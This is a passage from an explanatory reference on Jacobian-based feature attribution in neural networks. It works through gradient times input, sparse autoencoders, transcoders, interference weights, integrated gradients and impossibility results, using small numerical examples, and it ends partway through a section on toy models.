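# Failures of Jacobian-based attribution in neural networks, and whether they hide interpretable structure

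## What Jacobian-based attribution computes and what can go wrong

Jacobian-based attribution is a family of methods that estimate how much each input or internal quantity of a neural network contributed to a given output. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of parameters learned from examples, and the methods make their estimates by taking derivatives of that function. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a network's computation in steps a person can follow, use these methods mainly on language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text.

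The results of Jacobian-based attribution are often hard to interpret. Suppose a quantity inside the model tracks whether a text is in French. Attribution may trace it to one earlier quantity that also tracks French, as expected, and to twenty others that track legal citations, semicolons or place names. The method may have misjudged those twenty. The network may also really use this mix of unrelated quantities, or the twenty may have something in common that nobody has noticed. Telling these cases apart requires understanding what the method computes.

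### Gradient times input

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, evaluated at one point. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. This rate alone doesn't measure how much the input contributes, because an input of zero contributes nothing however large its derivative. Gradient-based attribution therefore usually multiplies the derivative by the input's value, and this product is called gradient times input.

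For a linear function with no constant term, gradient-times-input scores are exact. They add up to the output, and each equals how much the output drops when that input is set to zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a more general result for smooth models. Any attribution method that satisfies completeness (the scores add up to the change in the output from a chosen baseline) and two other common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder that is zero when the function is linear.

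Neural networks are not linear, so the remainder matters. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes a set of derivative-based scores for the tokens of a prompt and limits their causal interpretation to the "linear neighborhood of the input". The size of that neighbourhood depends on the network and cannot be determined from the derivative alone.

### Features, superposition and dictionaries

There is no obvious list of inputs to score inside a language model. Most language models are transformers, which keep a long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector and has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each token's vector separately using nonlinear units called neurons.

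Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied a likely reason, called superposition. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that researchers take to represent one property, such as French text. In superposition, the network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so their directions overlap and one neuron takes part in many features.

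Researchers train an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to undo this overlap. It rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. To compute a feature's activation, the SAE takes the dot product of the vector with the feature's encoder direction, adds a constant and applies a threshold. It then multiplies the feature's decoder direction by that activation and adds the result to its reconstruction of the vector. After training, people or other language models label each feature based on the texts on which it is most active.

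MLP neurons can also serve as a dictionary, in place of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a gradient-based attribution method on that finding.

### The feature-to-feature formula

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, placed one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output. An input feature j, read before the layer, has activation aⱼ and decoder direction dⱼ. An output feature i, read after the layer, has encoder direction eᵢ. With J for the layer's Jacobian, the attribution of output feature i to input feature j is

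attribution of i to j = aⱼ × (eᵢ · J dⱼ)

The formula follows from the chain rule. A small increase in aⱼ moves the layer's input along dⱼ, which moves its output along J dⱼ. The dot product with eᵢ picks out the part of that output change that feature i responds to. Multiplying by aⱼ scales this rate to feature j's actual activation. Strictly, the score applies to feature i's preactivation, the number the encoder computes before the threshold.

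An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function at each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. Its Jacobian is J = W₂ D W₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's slope at the current input. The common nonlinearity ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. The attribution is then aⱼ times a sum over the neurons that are on, where each neuron adds the product of its incoming connection from dⱼ and its outgoing connection to eᵢ. A neuron that several features share therefore contributes to all of their scores.

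The set of active neurons also changes from one text to the next, so the scores describe only one text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that, on one text, is important for a later feature. This doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect on another text, or whether the Polish surname feature is sometimes active without any effect.

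Farnik and colleagues consider a Jacobian between two sets of about 32,000 features, which has roughly a billion entries for each token. Only active features count, so with 32 active on each side, at most 1,024 entries remain. Among those, they describe the graph between two ordinary SAEs as dense. An output feature will usually have non-zero scores from most of the active input features, whether or not they are relevant to it.

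### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder removes the need for a derivative through the layer's neurons. It is a wide, sparsely active network that researchers train to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input, and then use in place of the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues show that an earlier transcoder feature j contributes aⱼ × (eᵢ · dⱼ) to a later feature i at the same token through the residual stream. This is the formula above with J set to the identity matrix. The term in brackets is the virtual weight between the two features, which is the connection strength found by multiplying out the weights between them. It is the same for every text.

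*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to whole models. Features also influence one another through attention, which is nonlinear, so the method fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the prompt. J then stands for all the linear paths that remain between two features. The result is an attribution graph for that prompt. Its nodes are mainly the active features, along with the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and reconstruction error terms. Its edges are the attributions between nodes, and the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation.

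Later papers such as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) use the same formula with the nonlinearities frozen in this way. Both then prune the graph to the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final output and the edges that account for 95% of the edge effect. This pruning removes weak edges but keeps strong ones, including those from apparently unrelated features.

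Transcoders are attractive because they make the interactions between features linear. Olah (2025) writes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that without them, researchers had to make unprincipled approximations through the nonlinearities or end up in "attribution hell". But transcoders also introduce a new source of error, because a transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does.

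### An example with a threshold

Let an output feature y depend on two input features with activations a₁ and a₂:

y = ReLU(2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − 1)

At a₁ = a₂ = 1, the preactivation and y are both 1.5. The feature is on, and the derivatives are 2 and 0.5. The attributions are also 2 and 0.5 because both activations equal 1.

These add up to 2.5, but y is 1.5. The difference is the bias of −1, a constant whose derivative with respect to every input is zero. Listing the bias as a separate contributor corrects the sum. Networks without biases do not have this gap. Golden points out in an online comment that the Jacobian of a deep network built only from ReLUs and linear layers without biases reproduces the network's output exactly.

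The threshold causes a different discrepancy, which appears when one removes an input by setting it to zero.

| Change | Fall in y | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a₁ | 1.5 | 2 |
| Remove a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove both | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Without a₁ the preactivation would be −0.5, but the ReLU stops y at zero, so y falls by 1.5 rather than 2. The derivative gives the exact effect of reducing a₁ while the feature stays on, which here means until a₁ falls to 0.25 and y reaches zero. Below that point, both attributions are zero, even though a small increase in a₁ would switch the feature back on.

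Individual attributions can misstate the effect of removal even when they sum exactly to the output. For example, y = ReLU(2a₁ − 1.5a₂) has no bias, and its attributions at the same point are 2 and −1.5, which correctly sum to 0.5. But removing a₁ lowers y by only 0.5, a quarter of its attribution. Smooth nonlinearities produce related errors where a neuron's output has levelled off (saturation). One standard response is integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a baseline.

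### Mixed attribution and its possible causes

Mixed attribution is this reference's term for an output feature that the method attributes to one input feature of similar meaning and to many of dissimilar meaning. This description depends on the attribution score and on a human judgment about whether two feature labels are related, and either may be wrong. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same output feature.

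The derivative may misstate the effect of removing a feature (derivative error). In the example above, a₁ has a score of 2 and a removal effect of 1.5, and with other numbers the gap can be much wider. Removing an unrelated feature with a large score might then change very little.

Interference produces effects that are real but serve no function. When feature directions overlap, activating one feature also weakly triggers later components that respond to the others. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because of this overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, stress that these weights do connect features in the actual network, but either increase its loss (the error that training minimises) or do nothing to reduce it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports one in a trained one-layer transformer.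 The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the model's outputs makes the continuation "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

Olah tentatively suggests that, under superposition, a feature that occupies ten neurons should produce one large response in a Jacobian, which belongs to the feature, and nine small ones, which belong to other things those neurons help represent. This is close to the pattern of mixed attribution. A similar pattern appears in the virtual weights of a feature that Ameisen and colleagues label "Say a game name". Its strongest connections include another feature of the same kind and one for ultimate frisbee, among many with no clear relation to games. When they reweighted the connections by how often the features are active together, the two related to games remained and many of the others dropped out. They caution that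 the reweighting relies heavily on these activity statistics and promotes some connections whose virtual weights are tiny.

A dictionary artefact is a connection that the SAE or transcoder has created. *A is for Absorption* documents one mechanism in SAEs. Sparsity pressure causes a specific feature to absorb the role of a more general one, which then fails to activate where it should. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the specific feature's decoder direction becomes a mixture of the two properties, while the general feature's encoder switches off whenever the specific property is present. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. On a text about New York, attribution would trace an output feature for cities in general back to the New York feature, and the general city feature would have no score because its activation is zero.

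Transcoders can create connections that the original function lacks, too. Olah trained a transcoder on a function that computes the absolute value of each input separately. One input vector, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appeared repeatedly in the training data, and the transcoder learned a feature for that single vector. At that vector, the transcoder's Jacobian attributes each of the first three outputs to all of the first three inputs, although each output depends on only one input in the original function.

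The remaining explanation is unrecognised structure, meaning that the inputs share a role that the reader has not noticed. In a case study by Ameisen and colleagues, a language model completes the name of an invented body, the National Digital Analytics Group, with the acronym DAG. Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three feed the same later features. Only the word's initial D matters here. A reader who knew these features from their usual contexts, which concern digital things, might well call their connection to "DAG" unrelated. Labels can also be misleading in a more direct way. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, one relevant feature responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

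*ADAG* (2026), a method for automatically describing attribution graphs, gives "locality bias" as a general reason for such mistakes. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes. Neither shows the feature's influence on later tokens.

### What each explanation predicts

Two kinds of experiment help separate the explanations. The first is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component and measuring the change in the output feature and in the network's loss. The second is changing the dictionary, either by training a new SAE or transcoder with a different random initialization, size or objective, or by using neurons instead. The table shows what to expect for the dissimilar input features.

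| Explanation | Ablation: output feature | Ablation: loss | Change of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative error | Changes by an amount that differs from the score | No fixed prediction | Scores and effects still disagree with a new SAE; a better attribution rule brings them together |
| Interference | Changes roughly as the score implies | Stays the same or falls, on average | Connections persist in any dictionary that recovers the same features |
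| Dictionary artefact | Transcoder: changes in the transcoder but not in the original layer. SAE: may change as the score implies | No fixed prediction | Connections disappear, or others take their place |
| Unrecognised structure | Changes roughly as the score implies | Rises where the shared role matters | Features may split or merge, but inputs with the same role return |

The simplest check for derivative error is to ablate the input and measure the output feature. Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features in their graphs and compared the influence between them, through both direct and indirect paths, with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, so strong scores tend to go with strong effects, but many individual scores could still be wrong.

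The same check does not distinguish interference from unrecognised structure, because the effect is real in both cases. The loss does distinguish them, but *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the sign of its average effect becomes clear only over a great deal of data. An input feature that seems useless on a handful of prompts may be useful on others. Retraining the network from a different random seed provides further evidence. When Olah and colleagues did this with toy networks, the useful weights agreed between the two networks but the interference weights did not. Training a new dictionary for the same network would not provide this evidence, because the overlap is in the network's own weights.

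SAE artefacts are the hardest to detect by ablation. If a decoder direction mixes two properties, removing the feature removes both, and the output feature may respond as the attribution score predicts. Changing the dictionary is more informative. Farnik and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with an added penalty on the entries of the Jacobian, and obtained far fewer sizeable connections with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality. The density of connections between ordinary SAEs therefore depends partly on the choice of dictionary. The missing connections were not necessarily artefacts, because the penalty could also favour features that hide real connections.

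A more direct check for transcoders is to make the same change in the replacement and the original network and compare the results. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which a replacement computes its output by the same mechanism as the original. One layer after a change, the effects in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so an explanation that spans many layers of an attribution graph needs its own test in the original network.

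## Where a derivative misstates an input's contribution

Gradient times input estimates an input's contribution by applying the slope at its current value all the way down to zero. If the slope changes over that range, the estimate can be far too small or far too large. Only some of these errors could make unrelated features look important.

### Saturated and barely active units

The function y = 1 − e^(−5x) rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1. It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input attributes only about 3% of the real effect to x.

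Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a version built from a ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the slope vanishes. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the score at x = 2 is exactly zero. This violates an axiom they call sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a non-zero score if an input differs from a baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), handles flat regions by replacing slopes with differences from a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores.

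Attention in a transformer saturates in the same way. It uses a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The derivative of a weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99. So a derivative taken through the attention pattern is smallest when a token attends almost entirely to one other token.

A neuron that is off has a slope of zero, as in the earlier threshold example, and this can hide suppression. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a₁ − 2a₂) is off when both activations are 1. Both scores are then zero, but removing a₂ would raise the neuron's output to 1.

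Just above a threshold, the derivative overstates an input's contribution. Suppose ten features, each with an activation of 1, feed a neuron that computes ReLU(a₁ + … + a₁₀ − 9.9). The neuron's output is 0.1. Each feature has a slope of 1 and therefore a score of 1, so the scores add up to 10, a hundred times the output. Removing any one feature switches the neuron off, which lowers the output by only 0.1. Counting the bias would again make the scores add up to the output, but each feature's score would still be ten times the effect of removing it.

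### Redundant and joint causes

For some functions, it is unclear what the right score would be. One example is y = min(a₁ + a₂, 1) at (1, 1), where either input alone would produce the output of 1. Both gradients are zero because the sum is 2, so a small change to either input doesn't affect y. Removing one input also leaves y at 1, and only removing both brings it down to 0. A researcher who ablates features one at a time would therefore score both at zero and miss the cause of the output. The three features for the word "digital" in the DAG example would show the same pattern if they fed a saturated neuron.

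The product y = a₁a₂ at (1, 1) is the reverse case, because the output needs both inputs. Each derivative equals the other input's value, so each input scores 1 and the scores sum to twice the output. Removing either input lowers y by 1, so each score correctly predicts the effect of ablation, but the scores can't serve as shares of the output. With a product of k inputs, the scores sum to k times the output. Transformers compute products when they multiply attention weights by the vectors moved between tokens.

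### Shattered gradients

In deep networks, the slope may also change so quickly that it describes almost nothing beyond the point where it is measured. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained ReLU networks with one number as input, one number as output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

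They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths of active neurons from input to output, so two inputs have similar gradients only if they share many active paths. For a typical pair of inputs, the correlation between gradients is 1/2ᴸ for a neuron L layers from the output, or about 0.001 at ten layers. In residual networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, as in transformers, and the correlation falls more slowly. Without normalisation, it is (3/4)ᴸ, or about 0.06 at ten layers. If the network also normalises activations and scales each layer's addition down to a tenth, the predicted correlation is still 0.7 at a hundred layers.

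Balduzzi and colleagues analyse networks before training, and they expect training to reduce shattering. Language models also have both residual connections and normalisation. The Jacobian of one MLP layer also passes through only one layer of neurons, so feature-to-feature attribution is much less exposed to shattering than a gradient from the model's output back to its input tokens.

### Integrated gradients

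Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method for neural networks, approximate the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the model. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

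With a baseline of zero, the line runs through the points (α, α) in both the redundant and joint cases. In the redundant case, min(a₁ + a₂, 1), both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so each input gets 0.5. In the joint case, a₁a₂, each slope equals α, which averages to 0.5 over the line, so each input again gets 0.5. The table compares these scores with the effect of removing one input at a time.

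| Function, with every input at 1 | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Fall when one input is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−5x) | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| a₁a₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| ReLU(a₁ + … + a₁₀ − 9.9) | 1 each | 0.01 each | 0.1 each |
| ReLU(2a₁ − 1.5a₂) | 2 and −1.5 | 2 and −1.5 | 0.5 and −1.5 |

Integrated gradients corrects the saturated case and makes the scores add up correctly in every case. But it gives identical scores to a pair of inputs where either is sufficient and a pair where both are necessary, although removing one input has no effect in the first pair and eliminates the output in the second. The scores in the last row don't change, because scaling all inputs together in a ReLU network without biases never switches a neuron on or off. The slope is therefore constant along the line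 from zero to the input, and its average equals the slope at the input.

### The case for using it on internal features

Researchers first used integrated gradients to score a model's inputs, such as pixels. The method can also be applied to features on either side of a layer, with a baseline where every input feature is zero. The formula is still aⱼ × (eᵢ · J dⱼ), but the method averages J over the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is a decent way to measure how strongly two internal features interact.

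The argument for integrated gradients starts from four requirements. The scores should add up to the change in output from the baseline, an input that the function ignores should get zero, networks that compute the same function should get the same scores, and the scores for a weighted sum of functions should be the same weighted sum of their scores. By a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, only path methods meet all four. A path method accumulates slopes along a route from the baseline to the input, or averages over several routes. Apollo Research adds a fifth requirement to choose among the routes. If the layer's coordinates are rotated so that the activation vector lies along a single axis, the coordinate on that axis should receive the entire score. Only the straight line keeps the other coordinates at zero throughout, so only integrated gradients, which uses that line, meets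 all five requirements.

The fifth requirement makes sense for a layer with no preferred axes, which is the kind Apollo Research had in mind. SAE features overlap and usually outnumber the layer's dimensions, so the uniqueness argument doesn't carry over to them directly. The requirement also has the odd consequence that, on a single text, the direction that mattered is always the direction of the activation vector, as a team member describes in the comments under the post. The team therefore combines scores from many texts.

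Another commenter rejects completeness itself and sees no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The reply is that without some such constraint, scores have no common scale. Completeness is useful for dividing up a total, but in the table's redundant case it moves the scores away from the effects of ablation, from the correct value of zero to 0.5.

### Dependence on the baseline and the path

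The choice of baseline can determine the result. If the two redundant inputs have a mean activation of 0.5 and the baseline is that mean, min(a₁ + a₂, 1) is already 1 at the start of the line, so both scores fall from 0.5 to zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) connects the choice to what it means for a feature to be missing, which is not always obvious. Apollo Research reports having no principled way to choose. A baseline of zero requires deciding whether biases should also start at zero, which makes it a less natural choice than it looks. With a mean baseline, scores don't add up consistently from layer to layer, because a layer's output at its mean input generally isn't its mean output.

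Attributions can also depend on how the data is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The raw gradient was the same for both, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline differed. Using a black image as the baseline in both encodings removed the difference for integrated gradients. SAE features are less exposed to this problem because a value of zero means the feature is inactive. However, setting all of them to zero at once produces an activation vector that may never occur on real text.

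The attribution also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients follows a straight line along which x₁ is the smaller number, so x₁ gets the full score of 1. The Shapley–Shubik method instead switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages over all orders. Whichever input changes last gets the credit, so each receives 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

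*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also objects that integrated gradients can be zero too. Its example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with the baseline at (−1, −1) and the input at (0, 0). The quantity inside the ReLU rises only from −4 to −2, so every slope along the line is zero and so are both scores, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would produce an output of 0.1. But the output is zero at both ends of the line, so there is no change to attribute, and completeness requires the scores to sum to zero. The example shows that an input with a score of zero could still affect the output if it were larger, which is a different question from how much the present input contributed. The same reasoning applies to the paper's smooth version, where the slopes are tiny instead of zero.

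Their method adds second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. Second derivatives help with products. At (0, 0), both slopes of a₁a₂ are zero, but the second-order term accounts for the whole output of 1 at (1, 1). Second derivatives don't help in a flat ReLU region, where they are also zero.

### Models with the same predictions and different gradients

A trained model's predictions don't fully determine its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, using a property of softmax, the function that classifiers and language models use to turn their final scores, called logits, into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number depends on the input. If fᵢ(x) is the logit for class i and g is any function, then a model with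 logits fᵢ(x) + g(x) makes the same predictions as the original, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g.

Suppose a language classifier has a logit of 2x₁ for French and 0 for German. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, gradient times input on the French logit gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 0. Adding 10x₂ to both logits raises the score of x₂ to 10, even though the probability of French remains 0.88 and still depends only on x₁. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on an image classifier by altering a logit-based heatmap that should locate a soccer ball, while the heatmap computed from the probabilities stays the same.

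Adding the same function g(x) to every logit can change the logits' gradients without changing the model's probabilities. Ablation doesn't detect this problem if the researcher measures the change in a logit, because g contributes to that change too. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits also avoids the problem, because g cancels. The gradient of the loss doesn't depend on g, but a small, fast ripple in the loss can still distort it. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10.

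The two language classifiers have different logits, and each gradient describes its own classifier's logits correctly. But a logit gradient can contain structure with no bearing on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret also tested where the recognisable patterns in image gradients come from. They trained some classifiers so that their logits better matched the distribution of the images, then used each classifier's gradients to pick the pixels that mattered least to an ordinary classifier. Gradients from the specially trained classifiers did this better than the ordinary classifier's own gradients. A gradient that looks meaningful may therefore partly reflect the data instead of the model's decision.

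Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, extends this concern to internal features, because training constrains a model's outputs but leaves much of its internal computation unconstrained. He proposes training models to be smoother. A commenter on that post argues more narrowly that models can agree on nearly all inputs of interest, and that gradients measure behaviour in directions that real data doesn't take. This matters in practice for features because the derivative with respect to one feature holds all the others fixed, and some features may never vary on their own.

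*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the inputs differently, so it limits what one can generalise across retrained models but doesn't show that any single model's derivatives are wrong.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger negative result about methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. SHAP is a widely used method that averages each input's effect on the output over the orders in which inputs can be added.

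For a model f with one input, a baseline of 0 and an input value of 1, completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0). If f(x) = x, the score is 1 and f is rising at the input. If f instead rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls to 1 at x = 1, the score is also 1, but f is falling at the input. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output.

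The theorem generalises this. Choose an example, one of its inputs, a neighbourhood around that input's value and any two behaviours that the model might have there, such as rising and falling. Consider any rule that uses only the attribution scores to decide between them. Its sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the worst-case probability of accepting the first when that is present. The theorem states that

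specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves equality, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, with a baseline that puts some weight outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains every function that has the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and continues outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption when the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear. The proof then adjusts the function outside the neighbourhood to give the score any desired value.

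The theorem doesn't apply to linear models or to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always answers the question correctly for small enough changes. Querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs also works, and an ablation is one such query. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, training might still favour models on which the scores are informative, but two findings make this seem less likely. For a simple family of polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of any complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. In experiments on trained networks, integrated gradients and SHAP also performed about as well as guessing.

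The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which integrated gradients satisfies, don't guarantee correct answers about nearby changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises it more broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. In an attribution graph with transcoders and frozen attention, the function between two features is linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to those edges. The question there is whether the linear function is a good substitute for the real one.

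### How close axiomatic methods stay to gradient times input

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* derives an upper limit on how much any complete, sensitive and linear method can differ from gradient times input, where the gradient is multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline. The limit applies when the d inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the method's scores change by at most L times any change in the function. If M is the function's largest curvature, measured by its matrix of second derivatives, the difference is at most L × d × M / 2.

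This guarantee is useful only for nearly linear functions. For 1 − e^(−5x), the largest curvature is 25 and L is 2, so the limit is 25. The actual gap between the two scores is 0.96, almost the whole output. The limit also grows with the number of inputs, and a language model's layer has thousands. The paper extends the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their corners, but the curvature at those corners, and therefore the limit, grows without bound as the smoothed network approaches the real one. The theorem explains why different methods agree when a function is close to linear, but it can't show that a particular layer is close to linear.

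### Which errors could produce mixed attribution

These errors can exaggerate a weak connection between an input and the output, but they can't create one, because a non-zero derivative means that the output responds to small changes in the input. Path methods similarly give a score of zero to any input that has no effect on the function, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls dummy. The origin of a weak connection that has been exaggerated still needs an explanation, such as interference.

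Saturation, redundancy and inactive neurons only remove or shrink contributions, but this can still change the ranking. Suppose a French feature acts through 1 − e^(−5a), while ten unrelated features each add 0.05 directly to the same output. With all activations at 1, the French feature scores 0.034 and ranks below all ten, although removing it would lower the output by 0.993 and removing all ten would lower it by 0.5.

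Barely active neurons are a more direct source of mixed attribution, since every feature that feeds such a neuron gets a score out of proportion to what the neuron passes on. Integrated gradients corrects this inflation. Inputs that multiply together can also inflate the total attribution, but each of them is necessary for the output, so if one seems unrelated, it is worth rechecking its label or role. Shattered gradients could give any connected feature a large score of either sign, and a sign that flips between nearly identical texts would suggest this problem. A shift shared by all logits could promote unrelated features only at the model's final output, where subtracting one logit from another removes it.

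Integrated gradients can spread credit over many weak features whose removal would not change the output. Suppose the output is min(sum of activations, 1), and the inputs are one strong feature with an activation of 3 and twenty weak ones with activations of 0.1. The activations sum to 5, so along the straight line from zero to the input, the slopes are 1 for the first fifth and zero afterwards. The strong feature scores 0.6 and each weak one 0.02. The weak features together receive 40% of the output, yet removing all of them would leave it at 1. Gradient times input gives every feature zero because the slopes at the input are zero. For image models, Kapishnikov et al. (2021) report in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that integrated gradients often highlights pixels in regions unrelated to the predicted class, and they choose a different path for each image to reduce this noise.

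## Toy networks whose mechanism is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a language model, so nobody can check whether an attribution is correct. Toy networks avoid this problem because researchers choose the function that the network computes. They can then examine where and why unrelated inputs enter the attributions.

### How small overlaps add up

One can estimate interference without training a network. In a 512-dimensional residual stream where each feature's direction is a random unit vector, the dot product of two feature directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. If an output feature reads along the direction of its one true input, its virtual weight from that input is 1, and its virtual weights from all other features are around 0.044 in size, with either sign.

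Suppose the true input and 50 unrelated inputs all have an activation of 1, so that each attribution equals the virtual weight. The unrelated attributions average about 0.035 in absolute value, and the largest is typically around 0.11, far below the true input's attribution. But their absolute values add up to about 1.8, nearly two thirds of the total absolute attribution.

Interference disturbs the output feature much less than this suggests, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Their signed sum has a standard deviation of 0.31. If the feature had a threshold of 0.5 and its true input were absent, interference alone would switch it on about 5% of the time.

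This calculation assumes that the directions are random and independent, that nothing nonlinear lies between the features, that all activations are equal and that 50 unrelated inputs are active. The absolute sum grows in proportion to the number of unrelated inputs and overtakes the true input's attribution at about 28 of them. The standard deviation of the signed sum grows with the square root of that number and doesn't reach 1 until 512 are active. Adding up absolute scores therefore greatly overstates how much interference affects the output.

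The assumption of random directions is the least safe. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions, and the overlap helped the networks reconstruct them. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

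Overlap can help when two features occur together. Suppose two features always have the same activation f and share a single dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. All four virtual weights are then ½, so each output is ½f + ½f = f, which is correct. Attribution assigns half of each output to the other feature, and deleting that connection would halve the output. Prieto and colleagues found that networks tend to learn such arrangements when the compressed space is small or when training penalises large weights, because these arrangements need smaller weights than keeping the features apart and filtering out the interference. An input that looks unrelated to an output may therefore have a useful connection to it simply because it tends to occur alongside the output's own input.

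### A toy model of interference weights

Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in a network that Elhage and colleagues had designed to study superposition. The network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then expands it again with the same weights:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

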